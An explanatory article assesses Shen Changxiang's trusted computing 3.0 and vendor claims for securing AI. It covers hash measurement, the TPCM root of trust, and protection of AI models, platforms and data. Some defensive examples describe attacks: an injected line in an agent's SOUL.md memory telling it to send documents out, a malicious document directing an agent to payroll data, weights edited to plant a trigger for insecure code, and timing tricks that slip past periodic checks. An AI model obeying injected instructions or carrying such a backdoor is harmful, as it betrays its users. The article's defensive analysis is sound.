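# Shen Changxiang's case for securing AI with trusted computing

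## Who Shen Changxiang is and what trusted computing means

Shen Changxiang (沈昌祥) is a Chinese computer security engineer, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a prominent advocate of trusted computing. Trusted computing means checking, from a protected starting point in hardware, that a computer uses only the software and settings it should. Shen's version, trusted computing 3.0, adds a separate protective system that checks and controls the computer while it works. Shen calls the result "active immunity", by analogy with a body that rejects whatever it does not recognise as its own.

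Broadcasters and electricity suppliers already use some of this work. Companies now sell it as protection for AI too, which raises the question of how much a tamper-resistant computer can do to make AI safe.

### Career and affiliations

Shen graduated in mathematics and mechanics from Zhejiang University in 1965. According to an undated staff profile from 四川大学 (Sichuan University), where he supervises doctoral students, he later developed an information processing system that worked at sea and on land, and a network for encrypted telegrams. He also led research on secure operating systems. An operating system controls which programs can access which files, and a secure one enforces those limits even against programs designed to bypass them. Much of this work was military. Shen holds the title of Model Naval Science and Technology Worker, and in 1996 he won the armed forces' first award for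 major technical contributions.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected Shen in May 1995. The Sichuan profile also lists Shen as a member of the State Council's expert committee on informatization (the drive to computerise government and the economy), an adviser to the office of the national cryptography committee, and chair of the China Computer Federation's committee on information confidentiality. The federation gave Shen its lifetime achievement award in 2019.

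Shen has influenced trusted computing largely through standards. Beijing University of Technology says the work of Shen's team led to a series of national standards. Under the Ministry of Public Security, the team also set up a demonstration base that pairs trusted computing 3.0 with the Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0, China's mandatory system for grading information systems and setting security requirements for each grade. The team's prizes include a first prize in the Wu Wenjun awards for artificial intelligence.

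This gives Shen's case considerable official support. In a speech in November 2026, he cited the Cybersecurity Law, the national cyberspace strategy and the protection scheme as the basis for trusted computing's strategic standing. That official support explains why Chinese organisations buy the technology, but it is not evidence that the technology stops attacks. The endorsement is also less independent than it may look, because Shen's own team has worked on the standards.

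The speech also had commercial ties. Shen gave it as the keynote at a forum co-hosted by the Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance, which the security company Huatech (可信华泰) helped found and now chairs. Huatech belongs to the state-owned China Electronics Corporation. The account of the speech comes from 中华网's *第九届可信计算产业发展论坛顺利举行，可信华泰独揽双榜荣誉* (2026), a promotional article about Huatech on the portal China.com. Huatech received two honours at the forum, one for its research team and one for a product that puts trusted computing into AI computing platforms.

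Huatech uses Shen's name in its marketing too. In June 2026 it published a white paper on defending against attacks by AI, whose title names Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. 中华网's *可信华泰发布《可信计算3.0防御Claude Mythos攻击白皮书》* (2026) presented "Academician Shen Changxiang's trusted computing 3.0" as the core of the paper. Another promotional article, 中华网's *从跟随到定义，可信计算3.0主动免疫领跑国际AI安全* (2026), credited the design to Shen's team and recommended AI machines from Huatech and a second vendor. None of these articles mentions Shen holding a post or shares in either company. But they mix Shen's general claims with the vendors' specific ones, and a claim about AI that appears beside his name is often a vendor's.

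### Hashes, measurements and the root of trust

In this field, calling a computer "trusted" means only that it behaves predictably. *Trusted Computing*, part of the documentation for the Chinese open-source operating system openEuler, reviews several international definitions and reduces them to the idea that a trusted system "operates according to a pre-determined design and policy". The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the main international standard, likewise calls an entity trusted if it always achieves the desired goal in the expected way. Neither definition requires the design to be a good one.

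To check whether a computer still matches its design, engineers need a quick way to tell whether a file has changed. They use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length called a hash, a kind of fingerprint. SM3, the Chinese national standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input gives the same output on every machine. For example, "abc" always gives a string that begins 66c7f0f4. Changing even one letter gives a completely different string.

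Computing a file's hash is easy, but finding a second file with the same hash is very hard. An attacker who wants to swap an approved program for a malicious one would need such a second file, and finding it by trial and error takes about 2^256 attempts. An attacker who can prepare both the innocent file submitted for approval and the malicious one that later replaces it needs about 2^128 attempts. Even that would take a machine making a billion billion attempts every second about ten trillion years.

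Computing the hash of a piece of code or data is called measurement. The hash of the approved version, which somebody computed earlier and stored, is the reference value. If H is the hash function, f the file on the machine today and f₀ the approved version, then the check is simply whether

H(f) = H(f₀).

If the two hashes match, the file is almost certainly the approved one. A mismatch means that something has changed, but it doesn't show whether an attacker, a faulty disk or a routine update caused the change. The check also depends on protecting the stored hash, because anyone who can replace it with the hash of a malicious file can make that file pass.

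An attacker who controls the program that does the hashing and comparing can make it report a match even when the hashes differ. A second program could check the first, but it would need checking too, so the chain has to end at a component that nothing else checks. Engineers call this component the root of trust, and every other check assumes that it is correct. It is usually a chip, because a chip is harder to alter than a file. In the international standard, that chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which the host computer calls on. Shen's design uses the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), which starts before the main processor and can control it.

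### One altered file

The chain of trust starts at the root of trust, and each level measures the next before letting it run. According to 中华网's *可信计算 3.0 产业生态持续完善 全链路安全方案赋能数字经济高质量发展* (2026), measurement on Huawei's Kunpeng servers covers the management chip that administrators use to run the server remotely, the start-up firmware, the processor, the operating system and finally the virtual machines.

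A single file shows what the chain is for. OpenClaw is a platform for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It keeps an agent's memory in a text file called SOUL.md. Suppose an attacker gets into the machine and adds one line to that file, telling the agent to send a copy of every document to an outside address. On a machine with a full chain of trust, the next start-up would go like this:

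1. The power comes on. The root of trust hashes the firmware, the small program that gets the machine going, and compares the result with the reference value. They match, so the firmware runs.
2. The firmware hashes the operating system. That matches too, and the operating system starts.
3. The operating system hashes the agent program, finds a match and lets it start.
4. Before the agent loads its memory, the protective software hashes SOUL.md. The file is one line longer than the approved version, so the hash is completely different, and the software refuses to load it.

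The fourth step follows a product advertised in 中华网's *筑牢AI安全底座* (2026). According to the vendor, the product measures the memory file with SM3 before every load, and if it detects a hidden instruction, it raises an alarm and restores the earlier version.

On its own, the fourth step would be easy to defeat, since an attacker could alter the agent program to skip the check. But the altered program would no longer match its reference value, so the third step would catch it. If the attacker altered the operating system to hide that change, the second step would catch that too. Hiding each change requires tampering one level further down, until the attacker has to defeat the chip itself or the protected store of reference values. The scheme is attractive because it reduces the problem of protecting millions of lines of software from tampering to the smaller problem of protecting a chip and a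 list of reference values.

openEuler's developers contrast this with ordinary antivirus software, which hunts for known threats one by one. Trusted computing works from an allowlist, so it blocks any program that somebody has modified or that the system does not recognise. It can therefore stop a malicious program that nobody has seen before, which matters more as attackers use AI to produce new ones quickly.

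The drawback is that somebody has to maintain the list of reference values, because every legitimate update changes a hash. An operating system is updated perhaps every few weeks, and its supplier can provide the new values. An agent's memory is harder to handle because it is meant to change. The vendor's solution is to make SOUL.md read-only and require the TPCM to authorise each modification. This protects the file, but someone still has to decide which changes to authorise.

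Measurement has two limits. A check at start-up doesn't protect against an attacker who hijacks a program in the computer's memory an hour later. Shen's continuously running protective system is meant to handle such attacks. The second limit is harder to fix. A matching hash proves only that a file is the approved one, so if SOUL.md already contained a harmful instruction when it was approved, it will pass every start-up check.

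### Safety, security and *anquan*

English-speaking engineers usually distinguish between security (protecting a system from attackers) and safety (preventing harm the system may cause without an attacker). Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), so "AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) can refer to protecting AI systems from attackers or to preventing harm by the AI itself. In Chinese regulation, it also covers control over what the AI may say.

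The ambiguity has already caused a disagreement about what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as a sign that developers in China and abroad agree that catastrophic risks require safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project thought this was a misreading, and pointed to standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 with input from ten of the signatories. The standards require developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and to guard against 31 kinds of risk. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list.

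Colville gives good evidence of what a model has to pass before it can launch in China, but weaker evidence of what any particular engineer means by the word. Colville also accepts that some of the 31 risks match international concerns. Each speaker's meaning, including Shen's, therefore has to be judged separately. In the November speech, the benefits Shen claimed for trusted computing were all about security: intruders stay out, stolen secrets stay unreadable and systems stay unaltered.

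Two dated speeches from autumn 2026 bear on the subject:

- **19 September 2026:** remarks at the TEDA forum on the development of China's car industry, on the foundation that intelligent transport needs.
- **5 November 2026:** keynote at the ninth Trusted Computing Industry Development Forum in Beijing, on the place of trusted computing in national cybersecurity strategy.

Shen does not mention AI by name in either report. The AI passages in the account of the November forum are about Huatech's products, and the closest Shen comes to the subject is intelligent transport. 证券时报's *中国工程院院士沈昌祥：发展世界一流的智能交通，必须筑牢安全可信保障底座* gives one sentence of his September remarks, which uses *anquan* twice, a word that can mean "safe" or "secure". Shen wanted a transport system that is green, *anquan* and intelligent, where a translator would probably write "safe", and said that it must stand on an *anquan* and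 trusted foundation, where "secure" fits better. Safety and security overlap in a car, since an attacker who takes over the brakes makes the car dangerous. But a bug in the braking program also makes it dangerous, even if there is no attacker and every hash matches its expected value.

Shen holds that important computer systems need protection that is built in from the start and works the whole time they are running. An AI system is software and data on a computer, so anyone who can alter the machine can alter the model, its instructions or its output. On this view, people can't rely on an AI system's other safeguards unless it runs on trusted computing.

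## How active immunity is meant to protect a computer

Shen argues for built-in protection because he sees three weaknesses in ordinary computers. Their designers cannot foresee every state a system may get into, so exploitable flaws always remain. Their basic architecture has no part devoted to protection. The usual defences detect only known attacks.

### Shen's complaints about ordinary computers

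Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Strategy of TC 3.0* that many security products are easy to bypass because they depend on the operating system beneath them. In the same journal issue, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2016) added in *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense* that firewalls, antivirus software and intrusion detection cannot defend proactively, because they block known viruses and then wait for the next update.

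Others with no stake in Shen's design have reached the same view. In *A Science of Cyber*, Schneider (2016) complained that defences improve only after an attacker has got through them. But this understates what antivirus software can do. In *The Status Quo Challenge and Improvement of Anti virus*, Xiao Xinguang (2014) pointed out that antivirus software also checks how programs behave, and that one good rule can catch many samples. Xiao works for an antivirus company, but the point is sound, since such software can catch a new virus if it resembles an old one.

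Shen gave the fuller argument in a speech in Nanchang in May 2019, which the newspaper 中国电子报 (2019) reported. He traced the weakness of computers to their founders. Alan Turing's theory of computation has no concept of attack and defence, and John von Neumann's architecture, the basic layout of processor and memory that most computers still follow, has no protective component. *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Shen co-wrote, attributes the omission to "the limitations of the times". *Rethinking general-purpose computing* (2017) likewise notes that Turing did not foresee how a few bits of clever code could take over a universal machine.

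This is fair as history, but it does not describe servers on sale today. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) describes Intel and AMD processors that encrypt memory and can prove to a remote user what software they are running. Shen needs the narrower claim that ordinary computers lack a protective component independent of the processor it protects.

### Can designers rule out flaws?

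In the Nanchang speech, Shen also said that designers cannot work through every logical combination in a system, so defects must remain and attackers will always find some of them. In *Guiding the security protection of critical information infrastructure*, another paper Shen co-authored, Li (2019) wrote that security risk essentially comes from the limits of human "cognitive logic".

A program with 64 on-off settings has 2^64 combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Formal verification can cover every case without testing each one. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks the proof. For example, a function might receive any 64-bit number and have to return a value from 0 to 100. It returns 100 if the input is above 100, 0 if the input is below 0, and the input unchanged otherwise. A short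 argument for each of these three cases proves that the output is in range for all 2^64 inputs.

Turing's results show that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is secure. An engineer can still prove something about a particular program, or write the program so that the proof is easy. USENIX's *Turing Around the Security Problem*, the summary of a conference talk, therefore goes too far when it concludes from Turing's work that reliably building secure software is "provably impossible".

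The labor required is a better objection. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. But AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs too, which should reduce the labor.

Shen's premise is too strong as he states it. Designers can rule out whole classes of flaw in a given component if they can do the work a proof requires. A weaker claim, about whole systems, still holds. Suppose someone proves that a library, used by a single-threaded program, cannot cause a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or mistakes that involve no memory error. It also does not cover the application that calls the library. For example, an application can use a faultless encryption library and still send the secret to the wrong person.

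Proofs also need something like measurement, because a proof holds for only one version of a program. If an attacker swaps in another version, the proof doesn't apply to it. A hash check can show that the machine has loaded the version the proof covers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Model and Development of Cyberspace Trust System from a Technical Perspective*, accordingly list formal verification, start-up checks and run-time measurement as complementary tools.

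### From power-on to the running system

Trusted computing 3.0 divides the machine into two systems that run in parallel, which Shen calls a dual architecture. The computing part contains the main processor, the operating system and the applications. The protection part contains the TPCM, the TSB and an encryption module. According to openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module*, the TPCM has its own processor, memory and operating system, and manufacturers can build it as a card, a chip or a block inside a larger chip.

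Suppose the machine is a server in a power company's dispatch centre, where operators open and close breakers on the grid. When someone switches it on, the TPCM gets power first and the main processor stays off. The TPCM hashes the firmware and lets the processor start if the result matches the reference value. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a version in which the TPCM sits inside the server's management chip, which already starts first because it controls the power. Huawei says this closes a gap of several hundred milliseconds in which an attacker could alter the firmware before the processor comes on.

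The chain of trust then runs up through the operating system, and the TSB keeps checking after that. According to a June 2026 vendor article on 中华网, it hashes the code of the kernel (the core of the operating system), the records the kernel keeps on each running program, and the system call table. That table holds the addresses programs go to when they ask the operating system for a service such as opening a file. An attacker who changes one entry in memory can divert every request for that service through malicious code without changing a file on disk.

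Intact code can still do something it shouldn't, and for that the design uses four-element access control. Zhang and Shen's 2016 paper spoke of subjects (such as running programs), objects (such as files) and the operations of reading and writing. The fourth element is the environment. A rule is then a function

allow(subject, object, operation, environment),

which returns yes or no. On the dispatch server, a rule might let the control program change the breaker settings provided that the kernel passed its last measurement and an operator has logged in at the console. The same request from a mail program fails because the subject is wrong. If the control program makes it at three in the morning with nobody logged in, it fails because of the environment.

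Somebody has to write these rules, which still requires foresight, though less of it. Listing the dozen things a control program should do is easier than listing the countless things it shouldn't, and the system blocks anything not on the list.

When a check fails, Huawei's TPCM can stop the offending process, block a suspicious module from loading, disable a compromised processor core or force a reboot. But a forced reboot also takes the server out of service, which is hard to reconcile with Shen's promise that attacks will not paralyse the system. He made that promise in 2016 and 2019 and, according to 中华网, repeated it in his November 2026 keynote. The checks might also miss attacks that flood a machine with traffic, because a flooded server may be running only approved software. Shen's 2016 paper opens with figures on such attacks, including nearly 380,000 large ones in the first three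 quarters of 2015.

The claim that the two systems are independent also has a weak point. The TPCM can monitor the computing part over a hardware connection, but according to openEuler, an agent inside the host's operating system collects the code and data for run-time checks. An attacker who controls that operating system could alter a table and try to send the TPCM an unaltered copy. Huawei's TPCM also measures the agent, which makes this harder, but the TPCM still depends on the host for some of the data it checks.

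### How different is it from a TPM?

Shen and colleagues divide the history of trusted computing into three versions. Version 1.0 aimed for reliability through fault-finding and redundant backups. Version 2.0 introduced the TPM, a chip that supports measurement, protected storage and reporting. They criticise version 2.0 for leaving the computer's architecture unchanged, which makes active defence difficult. In version 3.0, protection runs in parallel with computation and can control it.

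They are right that the TPM is passive. At start-up the host's firmware hashes each component and sends the result m to the TPM, which mixes it into a register R:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order, and software cannot wind it back without restarting the machine. The TPM can withhold a disk key unless the register has the expected value, or sign the value so that another computer can judge it. It cannot stop the processor, though. And if an attacker has altered the very first piece of firmware, that firmware can send the TPM false hashes.

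But a computer with a TPM usually has other protection too. Huawei's *Trusted Computing Framework* distinguishes trusted boot, which measures each layer and reports the results, from secure boot, which authenticates each layer in turn. Secure boot, which most PCs now support, prevents a machine from running firmware or an operating system without a valid signature. While the system runs, Linux can check files again whenever a program opens them, and openEuler documents a version that protects the stored hashes with a key kept in a TPM. The idea of a chip that starts first is not unique to China either. In 2017 Google described its Titan chip, which holds a server in reset until it has verified the firmware.

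The hardware also overlaps. Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture* describes a single framework that supports the TPM, its Chinese equivalent and the TPCM. openEuler's *Support Trusted computing(TC) feature for hygon CPU* describes a Chinese processor that contains all three. This makes it hard to accept, at least as a general rule, the vendor article's claim of a generational gap or its description of the TPCM as a chip independent of the processor.

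Shen's contrast is fair to the TPM as a component, but not to current international practice, which combines the TPM with other tools. His design mainly adds integration, with one protective system that checks the start-up, watches the running machine and has standing authority to intervene, under a common set of standards. That could matter a good deal to an organisation that would otherwise have to assemble the pieces itself, but somebody would have to measure the engineering advantage.

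### Who uses it, and who measured the results

The 2016 paper reports uses in power grid dispatch and "closed-circuit TV (CCTV)". "Closed-circuit TV" is probably a mistranslation of China Central Television, since Beijing University of Technology lists radio and television among the applications of the team's work. The paper says these systems meet the fourth of the five levels in China's protection scheme.

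In a May 2019 speech reported by 中国电子报, Shen cited trusted computing's use in 34 dispatch centres at provincial level or above, more than a thousand dispatch control systems, and over 100,000 nodes covering about 40,000 substations and 10,000 power plants. He said the technology had effectively resisted malicious attacks, but the report gives no test, attack count or comparison to support that. The scale does show that trusted computing can run on critical infrastructure without making it unworkable, even though it can halt the machines it protects.

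In October 2019, 中国电子报 (2019) reported that State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, was recording more than 9,000 malicious attacks a day at its outer boundary and that its defences had blocked them all. These figures are State Grid's own. The newspaper credited the whole protection system, which the industry had built up over nearly 20 years, and not trusted computing in particular. The count also includes only attacks detected at the boundary. It does not cover attackers who have already got past the boundary, which is when trusted computing matters most.

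The vendors' evidence is even weaker. When Huatech announced its white paper on AI attacks on 中华网, it said that practical use had verified its "white blood cell" platform, but didn't say who checked or how. In a convincing test, an independent team would attack two sets of otherwise identical servers, one with the TPCM and TSB and the other with well-configured secure boot and a TPM. The testers would record how often the team got in and what it could do afterwards. None of the published claims for the grid, broadcasting or Huatech's platform is based on such a test.

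### Required or permitted?

In the 2019 speech, Shen said that Chinese law, national strategy and the Multi-Level Protection Scheme had all come to require trusted computing. The scheme's baseline standard, GB/T 22239-2019, uses weaker wording. Most of its clauses set out what an operator shall (应) do, but those on trusted verification state that the operator may (可) use a root of trust to verify the system. These clauses cover start-up and system programs at the first level and extend to every stage of an application's execution by the fourth, but they use "may" throughout.

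The scheme is mandatory, but its wording leaves trusted verification optional. The clauses also mention a root of trust without specifying a TPCM. Separate national standards set out Shen's design for the TSB (2019), the overall architecture (2020) and the TPCM (2021). They describe how manufacturers should build the system but do not oblige anyone to buy it. Assessors and procurement officers may still favour it, and a supplier bidding for government work could easily feel obliged to provide it.

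### Flawed programs, distrusted roots and gaps between checks

Zhang and colleagues claim that trusted computing can make systems "immune to both known and unknown security threats", but an approved program may be flawed. For example, a website might build database queries from whatever visitors type into a search box. If an attacker types in a fragment of database code, the site could run it and return every customer's address. No file has changed, so every hash still matches. Access control doesn't help much either, because the usual program is reading the usual database. Some attacks on memory similarly make a program run pieces of its own approved code in an order the designer never intended.

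Shen would presumably reply that the design aims to keep an attacker from using a flaw to take over the computer. In 2019 he described its goal as protecting the logic that carries out the computing task from tampering. If the attacker tries to install a program or rewrite the kernel, the TSB can block the attempt. This is a real benefit, and it may limit the loss to one stolen table instead of the whole network. But "immune" is the wrong word for a design that contains attacks. OpenAnolis, a Chinese open-source community, puts it better in its white paper on trusted computing, *龙蜥社区 RISC-V 可信计算技术实践白皮书*, where it writes that trusted is not the same as secure but is the basis for security.

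Another worry is that the root of trust may fail or be controlled by someone the user distrusts. CNCF raises this about Intel and AMD, whose customers have to rely on the chip maker's root for proof of what a machine is running. The problem is more serious for the TPCM because it can stop the machine as well as report on it. In openEuler's account, an outside vendor supplies the management centre that sets the policies and stores the reference values. Whoever controls that centre can decide what the computer may run. Huawei's use of the management chip adds some exposure because administrators reach that chip over a network, although Huawei isolates the security functions from the rest of the chip.

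Shen proposes using Chinese cryptography and chips under Chinese control. This makes sense for a Chinese ministry worried about American suppliers, but a foreign customer, or a Chinese company worried about its own government, would only be replacing one party it has to trust with another. Engineers can reduce the problem by using two roots of trust from different makers and accepting the machine only if it passes both checks. If each root independently had a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of both being compromised would be 1 in 10,000. The risks would not be independent if the chips shared a supplier or were backed by the same government.

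Finally, checks at intervals leave gaps. The vendor article on 中华网 says the TSB is certain to catch a hijacked kernel thread or an altered system call "in the next measurement cycle". That holds only if the alteration is still there when the next cycle comes. Suppose the TSB checks a table every 60 seconds, and an attacker alters it for 6 seconds and then restores it. If the change starts at a random moment, the chance that a check falls within it is

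6 / 60 = 10%.

Nine times out of ten, a six-second change to the table falls between two checks and goes undetected, and six seconds is long enough to copy many passwords. An attacker who repeats the change ten times at independent random moments has a 65% chance of being detected at least once (1 − 0.9^10). But an attacker who can tell when the checks happen can avoid detection by starting just after one.

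Checking every 6 seconds would close this particular gap but require ten times as much hashing, and the attacker could respond by altering the table for just 3 seconds. Random timing would at least make the checks hard to dodge. Access control is a better defense because the TSB can judge each action as a program attempts it, without waiting for the next check. It could then refuse the write that alters the table, provided the write goes through a route the TSB controls. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to write to memory directly, without making a request the TSB could refuse.

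## How the scheme is applied to AI chips, platforms, models and data

Shen's design suits machines that run the same programs for years, such as the servers that control a power grid. It is harder to apply to AI servers, because much of their work happens on separate accelerator chips and their operators keep replacing the software and models.

### What Shen has said, and what vendors have added

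Shen says little about AI itself in his dated texts. In 2016, he and his colleagues wrote about viruses and other threats to information systems in general, and his 2019 speech in Nanchang was about the weaknesses of ordinary computers. He doesn't mention AI by name in either report of his autumn 2026 speeches. The closest he came was the September remark on intelligent transport, and he named no attacker or vehicle part in the sentence that 证券时报 reported.

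Shen's general argument applies fairly easily to AI models, because a model is data that software loads and runs. But the specific proposals, such as encrypting a model's parameters or policing an agent's use of tools, come from vendors. Most appear in the promotional article that 中华网 published in June 2026, which does not quote him.

In *基于TPCM可信根的主动免疫控制系统防护设计*, three Huatech engineers, Sun, Hong and Wang (2021), had already proposed using the TPCM to protect industrial control systems from unknown threats. Unlike an AI system, a factory controller rarely changes, so its list of reference values rarely needs updating.

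### Chips: does the root of trust reach the accelerator?

An AI server has an ordinary host processor and usually several accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the model's arithmetic. An attacker could alter an accelerator's firmware, the driver that controls it from the host, or the contents of its memory.

GPU memory is a weak point. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China*, point out that GPUs may lack protections that ordinary processors have. For example, a GPU may not wipe its memory after a program finishes, so the next program could read another user's leftover data. In January 2025 Nvidia confirmed seven flaws affecting its GPUs, whose possible effects included running an attacker's code and altering data.

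The TPCM can deal with part of this. The driver runs inside the host's kernel, so the root of trust can measure it like any other kernel code. As published, though, the scheme protects the host and does not extend to the accelerator's own firmware and memory. The chain of trust on Huawei's Kunpeng servers runs from the management chip up to the virtual machines, and 中华网 lists kernel code and kernel records as what the TSB checks while the machine runs. Neither description includes accelerators. A buyer would have to ask whether a particular product goes further.

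According to 中华网, when a check fails, the TPCM can cut the power and restart the machine, or erase its storage. A restart removes malicious code that exists only in memory. In a training cluster, however, thousands of machines exchange results constantly, and losing one can send them all back to the last saved copy. If a cluster of 1,000 servers saves its work once an hour, a shutdown at a random moment wastes half an hour on average, or 500 server-hours. An attacker who only wants to do damage could cause this loss by changing one harmless byte so that the check fails.

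Measurement also can't find a back door that the manufacturer built into the chip, because the firmware matches what the manufacturer shipped. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 accelerator, which Nvidia denied. Wang and colleagues recommend Chinese-controlled chips for critical sectors and strict inspection of foreign ones from design through to assembly. That is a sensible response to this risk, but a different one from the TPCM.

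### Platforms: three real attacks

The platform sits between the chips and the model. It includes the operating system, the frameworks engineers use to train and run models, and the tools that make a finished model available to users. Measurement should work well here, because platforms consist of ordinary program files. When a file fails its check, the TSB can refuse to load it or stop the process. Three incidents that Wang and colleagues describe suggest how much this would help.

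In 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, under the same name as a component of the AI framework PyTorch. An allowlist drawn up before the upload would have blocked it. But the package arrived through the normal installation route, so an administrator who installed the update and then made a new allowlist by hashing everything on the machine would have approved the malware.

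In 2024 attackers targeted thousands of servers running Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray ran jobs without checking who had sent them, and its developers disputed that this was a flaw because they intended Ray for closed networks. Ray could run an attacker's job even if every file in Ray matched its reference value. The TSB might still stop a job that tried to launch an unapproved program, but a job that copied files using only approved tools would be much harder to catch.

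The third case, in March 2025, involved flaws in Ollama, a popular tool for running models, that allowed unauthorised access and theft of models. Hashing does little to prevent this, so the defence has to rely on access control, for example by letting only a named service on the internal network request a model file.

中华网 proposes the same kind of rule for AI agents. With four-element access control, an accounting agent could be allowed to read invoices during office hours but never to open the payroll database, even if a malicious document in its input contained instructions to do so. This is probably the most useful thing the design offers for agents. It resembles one of four principles that Fang Binxing, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put forward in November 2026, that AI may call tools but must not widen its own permissions (光明网, 2026, *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险*).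 Software outside the agent can enforce that. The TSB can't enforce another of Fang's principles, that AI may plan but must not rewrite its ultimate goals, because an agent's goals aren't stored in a file that can be checked against a reference value.

### Models: hashing a 140 GB file

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training. Take a model with 70 billion of them, stored at 2 bytes each:

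70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

Hashing the file takes 140 seconds, assuming a speed of 1 GB per second. That delay is tolerable for a server that loads the model once a week, but awkward for a service that keeps starting new copies to meet demand. Engineers can shorten the delay by splitting the file into 14 pieces, hashing them on 14 processor cores in 10 seconds, and then hashing the 14 results together into a single reference value.

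Now suppose an attacker edits the weights so that the model writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company. The edit changes 700,000 of the model's 70 billion parameters, or one in every 100,000. The file's hash is now completely different, so the server refuses to load it. The check catches the edit without anyone having to understand it, which is an advantage because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its parameters.

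The next week the supplier releases an improved version. That changes the hash too, and the server can't tell the improvement from the attack by the hash alone, so someone must approve each new reference value. In practice the approver would rely on the supplier's digital signature, which shows who released the file, and on tests of how the model behaves. If the attacker edited the model before the supplier signed it, or has stolen the signing key, the altered model will pass every check and the server will load it.

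Customers also create new versions. Many store each parameter in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At half a byte per parameter, the 140 GB model takes up 35 GB and behaves much as before, but the supplier's signature no longer covers it, so the customer has to approve the conversion. The reference list also needs to include the small files that accompany the weights, because an attacker can change how a model behaves by rewriting a few lines of its standing instructions, without altering the weights.

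Once the server has loaded the model, the copy that needs checking is in the accelerators' memory. Checking it again at 1 GB per second would take more than two minutes, too slow for a check every 60 seconds. An accelerator could hash its own memory faster, but the check would then depend on the component being checked.

Hashing does not keep a model secret, but 中华网 also describes encrypting the weights with SM4, a Chinese national cipher, under a key that never leaves the TPCM. A thief who copied the disk could not read the weights, but the accelerators need them decrypted to compute. If the TPCM decrypted the whole file itself at, say, 100 MB per second, loading would take over 23 minutes. A designer would more likely have the TPCM unlock a second key and give it to the host to decrypt the model, so only the first key would stay in the TPCM. Either way, the decrypted weights end up in memory,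 where an intruder who controls the operating system may be able to copy them.

### Data: what has a reference value?

An attacker who can alter training data can influence the resulting model. To guard against this, a developer can hash a finished dataset and refuse to train on it if a later check fails. Hashing a very large dataset is slow but still practical. Wang and colleagues put the data for a large model at around a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. At 1 GB per second, one machine would need 11.6 days to hash it, and a hundred would need less than three hours.

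Preparing the data causes more trouble because every step produces a new dataset with a new hash. Developers remove duplicates, filter out poor material, correct errors and cut the text into the short units that models process. They could record the hash before and after each step, together with the program that made the change, so that an investigator could later find where an alteration was introduced. The record would not show whether the original data was any good, so it would not reveal a document that was poisoned from the start.

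Much of the data an AI system handles in use, such as a customer's question or a web page published that morning, can't be approved in advance, so it has no reference value to be compared with. Encryption and access rules can still limit who reads or changes it.

### How confidential computing differs

Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights and data while they are in memory, where they would otherwise be readable. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that even the operating system and the machine's administrator can't read it. In a process called attestation, the hardware can also sign a report on what is running inside, which a customer checks before sending any secrets. Bursell (2025), who runs the industry consortium that promotes the technology, argues in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*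 that it can protect AI at every stage, from the training data to the finished model's answers.

Nvidia's GPUs have supported confidential computing since the H100. The H100 has its own root of trust, and it can sign a report on its firmware and encrypt its traffic with the host.

Confidential computing and the TPCM protect different people. If a hospital rents a server to run a model on patient records, confidential computing is meant to hide the records from the company that owns the server. The TPCM helps that company keep intruders from altering the server, and whoever sets the TPCM's policies keeps control of the machine. The hospital would therefore care more about confidential computing, while a power company that owns its servers might reasonably prefer the TPCM.

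Trusted execution environments and Shen's scheme do not replace each other. A trusted execution environment encrypts a program's memory whether or not the program is malicious, and its signed report is useful only to a customer who knows which hashes to expect. Combining the two takes care, because a TSB outside the protected area could read only encrypted memory and could not check the code inside. Designers would have to put a checker inside each protected area and have the TPCM measure it first.

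### The NIST comparison and the DeepSeek appliances

The June article presents Shen's design as matching American policy. According to 中华网, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a concept note on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure on 8 April 2026 that has four main dimensions: security, reliability, explainability and privacy. 中华网 matches each to a feature of trusted computing 3.0, saying that the hardware root provides security, continuous measurement provides reliability, audit logs provide explainability and Chinese encryption provides privacy. It calls this a close echo, but cites no passage in which NIST mentions Shen's design. A concept note is an early proposal and does not endorse any product.

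In substance, only the pairing on security works well. A model that misreads one X-ray in twenty will keep doing so even if every hash is intact, so measurement doesn't make it reliable. An audit log can record that a model rejected a loan application at 10:42, but not why. Encrypting patient records on disk won't stop a model from repeating patient details it memorised in training. The comparison also doesn't address safety, which NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists separately from security, or accountability and fairness, which the framework also includes.

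Wang and colleagues cite a NIST document that is much closer to Shen's argument, an August 2025 concept paper on security controls for AI systems. It ties the security of an AI system closely to that of the infrastructure it runs on. The controls come from a catalogue that already includes integrity checks on software and firmware, and an organisation can meet the controls without a TPCM.

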